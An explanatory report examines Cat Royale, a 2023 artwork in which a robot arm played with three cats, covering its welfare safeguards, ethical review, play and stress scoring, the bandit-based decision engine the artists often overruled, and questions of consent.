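# Cat Royale: Steve Benford and Blast Theory's inquiry into trust in robots

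## What Cat Royale was and how it worked

Cat Royale is a 2023 artwork about trust in robots by the British artists' group Blast Theory, who developed it with Steve Benford and other researchers at the University of Nottingham. For six hours a day over twelve days, a robot arm played with three cats in a room the artists had designed for them. The arm waved feathers, dragged string, dropped balls and offered treats, while software tracked which games each cat seemed to like. Eight cameras recorded the encounters, and the artists edited the footage into a film for galleries. In the University of Nottingham's *Cats purrfectly demonstrate what it takes to trust robots*, Benford said the project was about designing a robot to enrich the lives of some cats, but its deeper subject was what it would take to trust a robot with the people and animals we love, and perhaps with ourselves.

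### The commission and the people

The question came from the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub (TAS Hub), a research programme that UK Research and Innovation, the national funding body, began funding in August 2020. A team from the University of Southampton, the University of Nottingham and King's College London ran it. The Hub defines an autonomous system as one that involves software, machines and people, and can act with little or no human supervision. According to *Cat Royale* (Cao, Tandavanitj and colleagues, 2025), the Hub thought it could not make such systems trustworthy without involving the public, so it set up a Creative Programme to reach people through art. Blast Theory became the programme's ambassadors, and their job was to deliver a high-profile new work.

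Adams, Tandavanitj and colleagues (2025), in *Cat Royale*, date the commission to 2022. Blast Theory says on its project page that work began in 2021, which fits better with the team's eighteen months of development before the premiere in March 2023. Science Gallery London and Queensland Museum, which both later showed the piece, co-commissioned it, according to the credits on the gallery's *Cat Royale* page.

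Blast Theory was then made up of three artists: Matt Adams, Ju Row Farr and Nick Tandavanitj. The group has made interactive art since 1991 and works from Portslade, near Brighton. Its partnership with Nottingham's Mixed Reality Laboratory, where Benford works, began in 1997 according to Blast Theory's history of its research, or in 1998 according to Tandavanitj in *From Studio to PhD*. One of their joint works, *Karen* (2015), was a phone app presented as a life coach, which let people feel what it is like when a technology company gathers too much data about them. In Cat Royale, as in *Karen*, the artists built a working version of a technology that worried them, made it attractive, and invited people to look at it closely.

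The team also needed people who knew about cats. Clara Mancini of the Open University brought expertise in animal-computer interaction, a field in which researchers design technology for and with animals and treat them as participants. Daniel Mills of the University of Lincoln advised on animal behaviour, and the RSPCA, Britain's main animal protection charity, also gave guidance.

### Research that artists lead

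Benford and the artists used a method they called performance-led research, described in *Performance-Led Research in the Wild* (Benford, Adams and colleagues, 2013). Artists lead the making of a new public work with researchers' support, and the researchers then study the work when it meets its audience. Practice, studies and theory run in parallel and inform one another. In Cat Royale the researchers first helped to build the robot's software and hardware, and afterwards reviewed design documents, meeting notes, video and the field notes of people who had been in the control room.

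The project began without a hypothesis, and Blast Theory was free to choose what to make. The idea of using cats came only after about six months, according to Cao and colleagues, or about nine, according to *How Artists Improvise and Provoke Robotics* (Benford, Garrett and colleagues, 2024). This open-ended method was a good way to find out what it takes to keep a robot working in front of the public for twelve days, since the artists had to solve every problem that came up or the show would stop. But the project had only three cats, all from one family, and no comparison group, which made it a poor way to find out how cats in general respond to robots. Benford wrote on the project page beforehand that the team would not be able to generalise from them.

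Benford, Schneiders and colleagues (2024) explain in *Charting Ethical Tensions in Multispecies Technology Research through Beneficiary-Epistemology Space* that the artists liked cats' combination of cuteness and aloofness and their large following on the internet, and that cats are also a manageable size. Adams and colleagues add a reason more closely related to the commission. People argue about care robots mostly in the abstract, with some hoping that they will fill gaps in social care and others fearing for jobs, safety and human contact. Automatic feeders, cat flaps and toys are already changing pet care, and many owners care deeply about their animals. A cat could therefore stand in for a loved one in a real trial, though viewers have to make the connection to a child or grandparent themselves.

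### The room, the cats and the timetable

The artists built the enclosure inside their own studio, and the public watched on screens elsewhere. It had high perches, dens, raised walkways, a scratching post, a water fountain, cat grass, several feeding stations and secluded litter trays. Carpet covered every surface so that the cats could climb anywhere. Schneiders, Mancini and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Multispecies Worlds for Robots, Cats, and Humans*, trace the enclosure's curves and strong colours to the 1970s interiors of the designer Verner Panton. The decoration had to look luxurious on camera, suit cats, which see fewer colours than people do, and make each cat stand out from the background so that a computer vision system could locate it.

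The three cats were Ghostbuster, a four-year-old Siamese, and his two offspring. Pumpkin, a ginger and white male, and Clover, a calico female, were both three. The cats already lived together, which made them more likely to be comfortable sharing the space, and they looked different enough for the software to tell them apart. Their owner, Ed, who works in theatre, moved into the studio with them for seventeen days, five for the cats to get used to the place and twelve for the installation.

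The cats spent two three-hour sessions a day in the enclosure, with a break of several hours in between. Over the twelve days that came to 72 hours, a quarter of the total time. For the other eighteen hours of each day they were outside it, "living normally" as the artists put it, with their owner close by. The makers' own wording can give the impression that the cats lived with the robot round the clock. Adams and colleagues write in a picture caption that the cats "lived there for twelve days", and Blast Theory's page opens in much the same way. After each session Ed took the cats out, and the team vacuumed, topped up the fountain, emptied the litter trays and made small repairs. The door stayed shut during sessions, so a cat that had had enough of the robot could climb to a perch or hide in a den, but could not leave the room by itself.

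Eight iPhones at fixed points in the enclosure filmed everything, producing 576 hours of footage. A vision mixer who had worked in television cut between the camera feeds in real time and added captions. The edited video streamed with a time delay to the World Science Festival in Brisbane, Australia, from 22 March to 2 April 2023.

### The robot and its toys

A Kinova Gen3 lite, a small commercial robot arm with six joints and a two-fingered gripper, stood bolted to the floor at the centre of the room. It can reach 0.76 metres and lift half a kilogram. The team wanted a weak robot that could wield a toy but not hurt a cat if the two collided. Its short reach also meant that a cat could get away from it by moving a little further off.

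The robot's two-fingered gripper could not do much with a feather or a length of string, so the team fixed the toys to 3D-printed attachments that it could hold firmly. The attachments hung beside the arm on magnetic racks, which kept the toys out of reach between games and made them harder for a cat to pull down. This made the robot fairly versatile, because a new game often required little more than a new toy. By the end it had more than 50 types of game, including an orange bird on a string, a battery-powered wriggling fish, a feather boa, a run of tubes for balls and a plain cardboard box. The artists designed the movements for each game in advance, and the robot operator, who started and watched over the arm, programmed new ones daily at their direction.

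Published descriptions differ on how often the robot played. Most give one game every ten minutes, but Schneiders and colleagues write that the software proposed a new game about six minutes after the last had ended. The robot played games or gave treats more than 500 times in 72 hours, an average of once every eight or nine minutes.

### One game, from recommendation to score

Schneiders and colleagues describe a game from the ninth day that they regard as typical. It began at 17:47, just over halfway through the second session. The decision engine, software that used scores from earlier games to pick a game and a target cat, recommended the "helicopter" game for Ghostbuster. The helicopter was a small, feathered, three-winged propeller on the end of a string.

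A recommendation had no effect until the lead artist, watching through a one-way mirror, accepted it. The artists turned down many, but the lead artist accepted this one. The Brisbane audience read in a caption what was coming. The robot operator started the arm, and about thirty seconds after the recommendation it unfolded and reached for the toy on the second rack. Its movements were already programmed, so the operator did not steer it, but had to keep a finger on a dead man's switch, a button that stops the arm as soon as it is released.

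The arm turned on its base and swung the toy helicopter towards the middle of the room. All three cats watched it. Pumpkin acted first, although the game was not intended for him. He crouched, wiggled, and pounced 64 seconds after the arm had picked up the toy. Ghostbuster joined in at 17:49, while Clover stayed in a den just under the ceiling and watched. Pumpkin then lost interest and went up to a walkway. For about three minutes Ghostbuster had the toy to himself, following it as the arm dragged it slowly in a circle. At 17:52 the arm lifted the helicopter into the air. Ghostbuster jumped, hit it repeatedly with his paws, and soon gave up. By 17:54 the toy was back on its rack and the arm had folded into its resting position.

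Throughout the game, the vision mixer chose between eight camera angles. In a viewing area on the other side of the enclosure, the Cat Welfare Officer, a specialist in animal behaviour, watched for signs of stress and could have had the cats taken out. After each game, the artists used the Participation in Play scale, which runs from 0 to 5, to rate how keenly each cat had played. The project used this rating as a stand-in for happiness. The rating went into the decision engine, and Ghostbuster's "happiness score" rose by 3 per cent.

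Schneiders and colleagues count the game as a success because the cats were safe, the target cat played, and the artists got footage they liked. They report that games of this kind happened several hundred times. People did much of the work. The software made one suggestion and received one set of scores. In between, an artist judged the suggestion and an operator watched over every movement, and the movements themselves had come from people. The audience saw little of this because the team had designed the robot to look as though it was dealing with the cats alone. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the intelligence behind the robot was "largely human, not artificial".

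### What the artists meant by a "cat utopia"

Blast Theory called the enclosure a utopia for cats, and meant the word to be ambiguous. The project page describes an ideal world with every comfort and luxury, and the team did put a great deal of effort into food, bedding and places to hide. But on the same page, the artists point out that people disagree about what happiness is, let alone whether a computer can measure or increase it. Visitors who read both have reason to wonder whether the promise of a utopia is serious.

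Benford, Schneiders and colleagues explain that they used the word "utopia" to make viewers ask what a utopia for cats would be, how software could know whether a cat was happy, and whether they would want something similar for themselves. They place this in a tradition, in art and in the study of how people use computers, of using ambiguity to make an audience think. One device in that tradition is excessive precision, and a caption announcing that Pumpkin's happiness had gone up by 2 per cent fits that description. When one of the university's ethics committees worried that talk of utopias and dystopias would polarise the discussion, the team kept the framing but accepted that it had to be clear about how it would treat the cats.

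Adams himself has offered a darker reading of Cat Royale. In *The Purr-suit of Happiness* (Schneiders, Benford and colleagues, 2024), he remarks that the cats "are of course us". He worries that if machines can satisfy every whim immediately, the satisfaction may become shallower and pass more quickly. On this view, a robot that plays well with cats all day is at least as troubling as one that fails.

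### The publications

The research appeared in several papers, some of which share authors or even a title. Two were published in 2024 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. In the first, on design, Schneiders, Mancini and colleagues mainly argue that whoever builds a robot for animals must also design the "robot world" around it: the objects, rooms, services and human roles. In the second, Benford, Schneiders and colleagues discuss the project's eighteen months in ethical review. A short 2025 paper by Adams and colleagues, subtitled *An Artistic Inquiry into Trust in Robots*, accompanied a video presentation and gives an overview of the work and its tour. A later 2025 paper by Benford, Barnard and colleagues, *Charting the Ecosystem of Trust in Cat Royale*, returns to the same twelve days to map all the people, rules and places that made the robot trustworthy.

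Members of the project wrote all four, largely from their own notes and recordings. Schneiders and colleagues state that they did not set out to evaluate how well the robot played with the cats. They say the team had an informal impression that the play was pleasurable, which the Cat Welfare Officer and the owner shared.

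## Care: were the cats well, and did they benefit?

Caring for a cat can mean keeping it from harm, giving it something worthwhile to do (known as enrichment), or making it happy. The artists promised all three. Before the event, they wrote a Zooniverse *FAQ* for the volunteers labelling cat videos, in which they promised to avoid harm, do good and let the cats take part voluntarily. They also hoped to offer "the best kind of cat hotel there can be". There is fairly strong evidence that they kept the cats from harm, but much less that the robot enriched the cats' lives, and the project's "happiness score" measured something narrower than happiness.

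### Keeping the cats from harm

Much of the protection came from decisions the team made before the robot moved. They looked for cats that already lived together, in a home near the studio so that the journey would be short, and with an owner who could stay with them throughout, including the five days they had to settle in. The enclosure had several feeding stations and secluded litter trays so that the cats did not have to compete. Schneiders and colleagues add that regular food and water were always available, so no cat had to deal with the robot to eat. The artists also turned down some of the treats that the software proposed, because too many would have been bad for the cats.

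Vets and specialists in cat behaviour advised on all this, as did the RSPCA and Lauren Finka, a welfare scientist working with the charity Cats Protection. The Cat Welfare Officer had a postgraduate qualification in animal behaviour and worked professionally in animal welfare. The officer watched the cats in the studio and the enclosure, and taught other team members to recognise signs of stress.

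Every 15 minutes during sessions, a tablet prompted the officer to look at each cat's stomach, tail, eyes, pupils, ears and whiskers, listen to its voice, and give it a Cat Stress Score from 1 (fully relaxed) to 7 (terrified). The schedule allowed for at most 864 ratings (four an hour for three cats over 72 hours), but the team has not published a count. The officer took the observations to a daily meeting, where artists, vets and some of the researchers decided whether to change anything.

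Kessler and Turner introduced the Cat Stress Score in 1997. According to the review *Methods of Assessment of the Welfare of Shelter Cats*, it is the most commonly used way of assessing cats' stress from their behaviour. Its developers consider a score below 3 acceptable and a higher score a problem only if it lasts.

Specialists disagree about how far to trust the scale. Finka, Ellis and Stavisky (2014), in *A critically appraised topic*, noted that the scores correlated with cortisol, a stress hormone, in some studies but not in others, and that the scale leaves out grooming and the way cats behave towards each other. Jacklyn Ellis (2022), in *Beyond "Doing Better"*, adds that the scale can miss a cat that is pretending to sleep. She cites agreement between observers ranging from 0.29 to 0.9, where 1 is perfect, and thinks training explains part of the gap. However, *Effects of a Single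 Oral Dose of Imepitoin on Veterinary Visit-Related Stress*, a 2026 drug trial, calls the scale well established and validated, with good to excellent reliability in several independent studies.

Some of these worries matter less here because a specialist was watching the cats between ratings and could notice a fright before the next prompt. A tense cat lying still in a den would have been harder to spot.

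Benford and colleagues report that the cats showed no signs of stress, that nobody had to withdraw them, and that nobody used the emergency stop. The cats mostly kept off the arm and went for the toys. There was at least one hazard. On the third day, a feather boa the robot was swinging caught on the tubes of the ball run. The tubes could have broken and hit a cat, and the operator stopped the arm.

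The best-supported finding about the cats' care is that they came through the twelve days unharmed. Several people were watching throughout and eight cameras were running, so an injury or a removal would have been hard to overlook. "No signs of stress" is a weaker claim, because it condenses what may be hundreds of ratings into four words. It could mean that every rating was a 1, or that the ratings were a mixture of 1s and 2s with an occasional 3.

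### A number for happiness

The artists wanted software to measure the cats' happiness because they thought the idea would provoke the audience. The computer scientists wanted something they could easily build. The animal researchers on the team doubted that any single, simple idea of happiness was scientifically valid. The three groups compromised on the Participation in Play scale. Benford and colleagues explain that the robot's job was to make cats happy by playing with them, so a play rating would best represent the AI's view of happiness.

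Ellis developed the scale at the Toronto Humane Society, so that staff and volunteers at an animal shelter could replace remarks such as "they are doing better" with something more exact. It has six levels:

| Score | What the cat does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Plays enthusiastically, moving around |
| 1 | Plays tentatively, moving around |
| 2 | Plays enthusiastically without leaving its place |
| 3 | Plays tentatively without leaving its place |
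| 4 | Watches the toy but does not engage |
| 5 | Shows no interest, or retreats |

On Ellis's scale, 0 is the best score. Schneiders and colleagues describe the levels in the opposite order, from no interest up to enthusiastic play, so the team may have reversed the scale. Anyone who analyses the ratings later will need to know whether a high score is good or bad.

This scale was a reasonable choice because animals typically play only when their other needs are met, which makes play a plausible sign of well-being, and because the scale is easy to use live. After an hour's training, Ellis's raters agreed closely with her own scores, at 0.89 on average. But she set the levels without consulting other specialists, and she acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the scale on enough cats to confirm that it tracks well-being. Schneiders and colleagues do not report whether the artists took her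 training. The artists were also rating games they had designed, in a show they needed to succeed.

The scale is also a poor guide to happiness because a cat that only watches gets a 4, the second-worst score, although watching is a large part of how cats hunt. Clover may have been enjoying herself as she looked down at the toy helicopter from her den. The worst score covers both a bored cat and one that backs away in fear. Ellis used the scale alongside three others, for stress, response to petting and appetite, because any one of them could mislead. For example, one cat in her shelter began to eat better but remained badly stressed. Cat Royale also used the Cat Stress Score, but based its happiness score only on play.

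The audience in Brisbane saw the result in captions, as a percentage. Schneiders and colleagues do not explain how a rating from 0 to 5 became a rise of 2 or 3 per cent. They knew such numbers could mislead, and cite a 2015 study by Shaun Lawson and colleagues, *Problematising Upstream Technology through Speculative Design*, in which cat owners were ready to trust data about their pets that had little scientific validity. The percentage may have worked well as a provocation, but it shows at most that one of the cats joined in a game.

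### Did the play do them good?

Play can reasonably be expected to benefit a cat. In *Cats just want to have fun*, Henning, Nielsen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,591 cat guardians in 55 countries and found that more playful cats, and cats that played a greater number of games, scored higher for quality of life. The survey could not establish that play caused the higher scores, since a cat that feels well may play more.

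Schneiders and colleagues cite a warning that screen games may harm cats' welfare by triggering their urge to hunt without giving them anything to catch. The robot's toys were solid objects that a cat could grab, bite and drag away. When Clover eventually carried off an orange toy bird, the team counted it as good for her.

The team also noticed that the cats waited at the enclosure door, apparently wanting to go in, and that they came down from their perches to play for several minutes at a time. Over the twelve days they seemed to grow more confident rather than bored. Their owner thought they enjoyed the play, and his opinion deserves some weight because he knew how they behaved at home.

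But a cat waiting at the door might want the robot, the treats, the cat grass or a high perch. The team changed the cats' whole surroundings at once and made no comparison that could separate the robot's effect from the room's. For example, they had no days when the arm stayed still or when a person waved the same toys. We could have learned something about these three cats from such a comparison, if not about cats in general.

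The play and stress scores might help show whether the cats were well and benefited, but the team has not published them. Cao and colleagues describe a log of the time, toy and artists' play rating for each of the 500 or so games, as well as frequent stress reports from the welfare officer. They suggested comparing the cats' play with earlier findings about cats. The project's papers on design, ethics and artist-led research don't give averages or ranges for either score, or describe how the scores changed over the twelve days.

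### What the footage can add

Hartley, Ho and colleagues (2026) have released a large part of the video to other researchers in *Cat Royale Comprehensive Dataset*. It includes 20,000 images with each cat outlined, 5,000 images marked with the positions of paws, eyes and other body parts, and just over 800 30-second clips with labels or written descriptions. They do not list the play ratings or stress scores among its contents.

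A clinical animal behaviourist used a published guide to cats' emotions to label the main thing each cat was doing in the clips. Of the 1,442 actions, 507 were resting, 336 staring and 327 exploring. Another 61 were object play and 58 were hunting or predatory behaviour, together about 8 per cent of the total. That share is modest, given that Hartley and colleagues chose clips from around the robot's games and favoured those with the most movement. One action was fleeing or avoidance.

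These figures fit the team's account that the cats were rarely afraid. They also suggest that a cat on camera was usually not playing, even while the robot was performing. Neither conclusion is firm. The behaviourist gave each cat one label per clip, so a brief pounce during a long rest could go unrecorded. The researchers removed clips too complicated for a single label, which may have included some of the liveliest play. They also filtered out clips that showed only one resting cat, so the behaviourist might never have seen a frightened cat lying motionless in a den. The label "staring" could mean idle curiosity or the start of a hunt.

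Other specialists can now label the same clips without knowing what the artists thought of each game, and see whether they agree. They cannot fully repeat the stress ratings, because the cats' pupils are too small to read in some videos. The clips were also chosen for activity, so they do not give a fair picture of a whole day. That would require the full 576 hours, which include the quiet periods between games. Comparing those periods with the games would come closer than anything published so far to showing what the robot itself added.

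Cao and colleagues have built a prototype tool for this kind of work, which estimates how long each cat spent near features such as the robot, the fountain and the dens. In one example, the tool estimated that Pumpkin spent far more time by the robot than at the fountain or the grass. The team offered this example to illustrate the tool, and it should not count as evidence that he liked the robot, because the software sometimes mistook toys for Pumpkin and the toys were by the robot.

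The dataset exists because the original plan did not work out. The artists had hoped that computer vision would warn them when a cat was about to pounce, or measure how happily it was playing. There was almost no footage of cats playing with robots to train such a system on, so people watched and scored the cats instead, while cameras recorded the missing footage. Cao and colleagues present this as an advantage of letting artists lead AI research, because artists improvise a working system first and the data come afterwards.

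Other cats could eventually benefit if the data lead to better monitoring of animals' health and mood. Hartley and colleagues tested two models on finding and naming the cats' actions. The better one scored about 17 out of 100, which they consider far too low for practical use. Both models date from 2023 or earlier, so the result is a poor guide to what the strongest systems of late 2026 could do.

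### Eighteen months of ethical review

Three university committees examined the project before it went ahead. One was the Animal Welfare and Ethical Review Body, which oversees all research with animals at the university. Its members include vets, scientists and lay people, who weigh a project's scientific benefit against its harm to the animals. They also apply the "3Rs" of animal research: replace animals where possible, reduce their number, and refine procedures so they suffer less.

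This body refused the first application because "there was no clear experimental design" and because the team had not made clear what data it would collect. An adviser had already noticed that the draft named cat welfare as the main goal, although its background was mostly about the public's mixed feelings towards automated systems.

The team rewrote its aims to cover both cats and people. It explained that it was making an artwork and developing a technology through repeated trials with the cats, not testing hypotheses about cat psychology. The committee accepted that much of the data would be subjective and let the team begin introducing cats to the robot, but remained uneasy about the line between art and science.

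The computer science committee then approved the parts of the project that involved people, but it still had concerns about the cats and the university's reputation. The science faculty therefore sent the team to a third committee, at the veterinary school, when the project was in its last month of development. The vets asked whether the habituation period was long enough, whether anyone would monitor the cats outside the enclosure, and how well qualified the welfare officer was. The team could settle these points in its written welfare protocol. The cats' freedom to leave the room was harder to settle, and the door stayed shut during sessions.

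The veterinary committee also worried that the public or other scientists would mistake the work for an experiment on animal behaviour. It required the team to call Cat Royale a "one-off exercise" whose results do not generalise to other cats, breeds or social groups, and agreed the wording for the website and press releases with them. The concern was reasonable, since the project used two rating scales from animal welfare research and showed the public percentages based on one of them. Benford and colleagues admit that they could have looked like tourists in another discipline, taking its methods and leaving others to deal with the damage.

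### Who benefits, and what counts as knowledge

To explain why the review was so difficult, Benford and colleagues drew a map that they call beneficiary-epistemology space. One axis shows whether research is meant to benefit people or animals. The other shows what a discipline accepts as knowledge. At one end are objective findings from experiments, and at the other are interpretations in which the researcher's own viewpoint plays a part. They place the project and its committees roughly as follows:

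| | Who should benefit | What counts as knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Cat Royale | People and animals | Interpretation, through making and reflecting on a work |
| Computer science committee | People | Design-led and artist-led work is familiar |
| Veterinary school's committee | Mainly animals | Scientific method |
| Animal welfare body | Mainly people, as in medical research | Scientific method |

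The map explains the dispute over experimental design. The two committees in the lower rows thought a project without a hypothesis offered little to justify any risk to the cats. The computer science committee had seen artist-led projects before but had no experience with animals. Benford and colleagues recommend that other teams draw such a map at the start to see what expertise they lack.

The team describe the map as simplified, and they made it after the event, from the applicants' side. It also records intentions. Cat Royale is partly on the animal side because the team meant the cats to benefit, and its position would be the same whether or not the cats did.

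Mancini, the team's specialist in animal-computer interaction, had proposed with Eleonora Nannoni that research should benefit the particular animals that take part, as well as protect them and give them ways to consent or refuse. By that standard, whether Clover, Pumpkin and Ghostbuster gained anything was a central question, whatever view of knowledge one takes.

Benford and colleagues conclude that harms were easier to identify and reduce than benefits were to explain. Their account of the review mostly supports this. The team could usually respond to a named risk with a precaution, such as a qualified observer or a stop button. The closed door was an exception, because it protected the cats by restricting them. Discussion of benefits kept returning to whether the project could produce valid knowledge. The team concedes that, even if it had not harmed the cats, it had no clear objective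 grounds for claiming to have helped them.

Their explanation for this is only partly convincing. They point out that much laboratory research does certain and immediate harm to animals, while the benefit to society is uncertain and may be years away. In Cat Royale, the harms were only possibilities, and the benefit to the cats, an enjoyable game, was supposed to happen immediately, in front of eight cameras.

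A simpler reason is that the team had defined harm but not benefit. They would take a cat out of the enclosure if it showed fear or stress. They had no equivalent rule for enrichment, such as a level of play that would show the robot was working, or a comparison with how the cats behaved at home. Even with three cats, the team could have alternated sessions in which the robot played with sessions in which it stayed still, and had someone who did not know the purpose rate the cats' behaviour. But the audience in Brisbane would then have spent long stretches watching an inactive robot.

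## Autonomy: what the machine, the people and the cats decided

The artists' reluctance to show an idle robot also limited what its software could recommend. In March 2023, the team discussed adding a "do nothing, relax" option to the list of games, so that the decision engine could recommend leaving the cats alone. Matt Adams decided against it. Salimbeni, the doctoral student who built the engine, suggests in the thesis *Decoding AI Art* (2024) that Adams wanted to avoid dull stretches for the audience. Salimbeni thought the option could have been fundamental to getting the best out of the software. Without it, the engine could suggest only games and treats for a tired cat.

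### What the cameras contributed

The original plan relied heavily on computer vision. One program would recognise each cat and another would classify its pose, while an overhead camera measured how far the cats were from the robot. The team trained the system on 7,353 videos of cats, which volunteers on the Zooniverse website had labelled with what each cat was doing and how happy it looked.

Published accounts differ on how much of this worked. Schneiders and colleagues describe a system that identified the cats and their positions so that the robot could aim games at a particular cat, and they include a screenshot with boxes drawn around Pumpkin and Clover. But Salimbeni writes that the team never fully implemented recognition of individual cats, and that on 21 March the camera feed was not yet connected to the decision engine. The twelve days had probably begun by then, because the project's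 576 hours of footage, exactly what eight cameras would record in 72 hours, include a session from 20 March.

Salimbeni adds that the engine had few inputs for much of the exhibition and that its final version used only the cats' locations. Most likely, the vision system could find cats in a picture but gave the engine their locations at most, and only for part of the run. The engine did not need vision to choose a target cat, since it could recommend the helicopter for Ghostbuster from his past responses to it.

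### How the engine chose a game

Salimbeni used a method called a contextual multi-armed bandit, which websites often use to personalise what they show. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts must divide coins between trying new machines (exploration) and playing the one that has paid best so far (exploitation). In Cat Royale, the games were the machines and the play ratings were the payouts. "Contextual" means the estimated payouts also depend on the circumstances, such as whether Clover is on the floor or in a high den.

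A setting called epsilon controlled the balance. Salimbeni does not give its values, but in the standard version of the method, the software picks at random with probability epsilon and otherwise picks the option with the best average. Here is an illustration with invented numbers, in which a higher rating means keener play:

| Game | Clover's ratings so far | Average | Chance of selection if epsilon is 0.3 |
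|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 5, 4 | 4.5 | 80% |
| String | 3, 2 | 2.5 | 10% |
| Ball | 2 | 2.0 | 10% |

The bird gets 70 per cent for having the best average, plus a third of the 30 per cent that the software distributes at random. If Clover then ignores the bird and it scores 0, its average falls to 3, which is still the highest. The string overtakes it only after a second 0. A simple average can therefore be slow to reflect a cat's boredom, and Salimbeni reports that the real system had difficulty when the cats lost interest in their preferred games.

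The engine began with mostly random trials and moved towards favoured games as ratings accumulated. Adams wanted more variety to hold the audience's attention, and the team could provide it by raising epsilon, the proportion of random trials, whether or not the cats wanted a change.

Cao and colleagues, who include Salimbeni, call the engine "rule-based", which usually means that people wrote the rules by hand. The thesis is probably the better source because it describes the method in more detail. Without the camera feed, though, the engine was a fairly simple device for comparing past scores.

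Visitors to the London exhibition read that the set-up allowed the AI to learn each cat's preferences over time. Schneiders and colleagues say much the same when they explain the design, but they are more cautious when they discuss the results, writing that it "may even be possible for a future robot" to learn a cat's preferences and adapt to them.

The evidence better supports the cautious version. There were about 500 games and treats of more than 50 types, or roughly ten tries per type, and the team added some types partway through. Ten ratings might be enough to show that Clover loved the orange bird, but not to rank a dozen games she liked moderately, especially if her response also depended on where she was sitting. Salimbeni thinks the algorithm performed "surprisingly well", but does not report whether the games it favoured earned better ratings than the ones it picked at random.

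### What the artists overruled

The artists rejected 226 of the engine's recommendations. If each of the 500 or so games and treats came from a recommendation they accepted, the engine made about 726 in total and the artists rejected about three in ten. This estimate is rough, partly because the artists chose 17 of the games themselves.

Schneiders and colleagues quote the artists' logged reasons for rejecting the engine's recommendations. The artists rejected a ping-pong ball game for Clover because it was repetitive, and a meat stick because she had already had enough treats that session. They rejected a kicking toy for Ghostbuster because the poorly calibrated movement "breaks" the arm. The engine also recommended dropping a ball into the ball run when an earlier ball was stuck there.

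Many of these objections concerned simple facts that the engine did not have. A programmer could have made it count treats or avoid repeating a game too soon. Other decisions needed someone to watch the cats. On the eighth day, an artist noticed Clover looking at the ball run and requested that game for her. A contextual engine with a working camera feed was supposed to make this sort of decision.

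The figures are not a reliable measure of the software's performance, because an artist might accept a recommendation when any game would have done, and a list of games in random order would also have produced plenty of acceptable suggestions. Schneiders and colleagues do not say how many rejections each reason accounted for, so it is unclear how often the artists rejected a recommendation to protect the cats and how often they did so to improve the show.

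Nick Tandavanitj told Salimbeni that the AI's decisions often led to "plateaus", long periods in which neither the cats nor the robot did anything. The artists wanted to explore what a machine would do if left to itself, but they also knew that viewers expect something to happen. They sometimes suggested a game manually, and chose livelier moments for the edited video. When the team noticed that the cats were less active in the afternoons, they decided not to add the time of day to the engine's inputs, although a system designed only around the cats might have used that information to let them sleep.

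During development, the team considered having a person secretly control the arm while the public believed an AI was doing it. Cao and colleagues compare the final system to "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which a hidden person does what a robot cannot yet do. The comparison fits the scoring and safety monitoring, but the engine made its own recommendations, and the artists accepted most of them.

### The operator and the feather boa

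Once an artist had accepted a game, one of two robot operators took over. The operator could stop the game by releasing the dead man's switch, even if both the engine and the artist had chosen it. A separate emergency button cut the power.

The incident on the third day, when the feather boa caught on the ball run, shows how this worked. At 12:37, towards the end of the morning session, the engine recommended the boa game for Pumpkin. This was a sensible choice given its data, because the robot had used the boa successfully once, the day before, and Pumpkin had received the top score.

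When the boa caught, the operator released the switch. The operator then used six on-screen sliders, one for each joint, to untangle the boa and move the arm to a safe position, and continued the game. After the session, the team shortened the boa's stick so that it would not hit the tubes again.

Interventions like this affected what the engine could learn. When the operator changed a movement, the cats were responding to a different game from the one the artists had designed, but the ratings still went into the engine's data. When the artists rejected a game, the engine got no data on how the cats would have responded. If a ball blocked the ball run for a whole session, for example, the engine would get no new data on whether Clover liked it. Its later recommendations therefore reflected the artists' choices and the condition of the equipment as well as the cats' tastes.

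### Clover and the orange bird

At 10:45 on the tenth day, Clover discovered that she could overpower the robot. The arm was about to finish a game with the orange bird, a toy she liked far more than most, and she kept pulling. With the last section of the arm upright, her pull from one angle loosened a joint and the arm dropped. An error message appeared in the control room, and the operator briefly could not move any of the joints. The interruption also cancelled the game.

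Clover kept attacking the toy and eventually dragged it away. Its string caught on the water fountain and tipped the fountain over. Schneiders and colleagues write that she stripped the bird from the robot, but *Tangles* (Benford, Garrett and colleagues, 2025) reports that the operators released it deliberately. They could see the arm bending and decided to let her have the toy. Because the bird might fly back and hit her if the gripper opened while she was pulling, they waited until she loosened her grip before making the robot drop it.

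*Tangles* argues that collisions between robots and living bodies, which engineers usually try to prevent, will become routine as robots move into homes, and that some can be enjoyable. The researchers held a two-day workshop in which they bumped into telepresence robots, walking aids and a four-legged robot. From this they divided a collision into nine stages: consent, preparation, launch, contact, ripple, sting, untangling, debris and reflection.

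Clover's fight for the bird has most of the elements of what the authors call a "tangle", an episode in which several parties get caught up with one another, separate and get caught up again. When the arm picked up the toy, she came down from her perch and crouched, which the authors interpret as the beginning of consent. Several tugs-of-war followed before the toy was released, and the tipped fountain was the debris. The operator was caught up too, despite being in another room, and for a time wanted to end the encounter but could not.

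The arm moved at no more than 25 centimetres a second, so a cat could usually duck out of its way. The operator had to notice a problem, think of a response and start a new movement, which took much longer. Clover therefore had more control over the moment of contact than the operator responsible for her safety did.

But the authors chose a single dramatic episode and analysed it afterwards, and they acknowledge that they had little access to the cat's experience. Her persistence is good evidence that she wanted the bird, but it is less clear whether she found several minutes of pulling exciting or frustrating.

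### Consent behind a closed door

The team relied on two kinds of consent, following Mancini's work on research ethics. Mediated consent comes from a guardian who can represent the animal's interests, in this case mainly Ed, the cats' owner. The animal itself gives contingent consent, by approaching or withdrawing. The two are meant to make up for each other's limits. Pumpkin did not know that he was in an artwork, so Ed had to consider the plan for the twelve days on his behalf. Ed could not know how Pumpkin would feel about a particular game, but Pumpkin could show this by turning away.

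The room gave the cats freedom to refuse the robot, but the closed door kept them from leaving. Their confinement became one of the hardest questions in the ethical review.

Benford and colleagues' account of the review says everyone agreed that a frightened cat should come out, but it was less clear what to do if a cat was bored and more interested in what was going on outside. Unless the cats had a flap to let themselves out, someone would have to notice the boredom and decide that it mattered.

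Safety was one reason to keep the door closed. The space just outside was narrow, dark and full of cables and computers, and someone might leave the door to the street open for ventilation. Researchers in animal-computer interaction want animals to make their own choices, but they also believe a project must not endanger them. The team argued that this justified putting safety first. Either Ed or the welfare officer could have the cats taken out.

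The other reason was that the artwork needed cats. If all three had left, the audience would have seen only a robot waving a feather. The team also wanted viewers to think about the larger questions without worrying about these particular animals.

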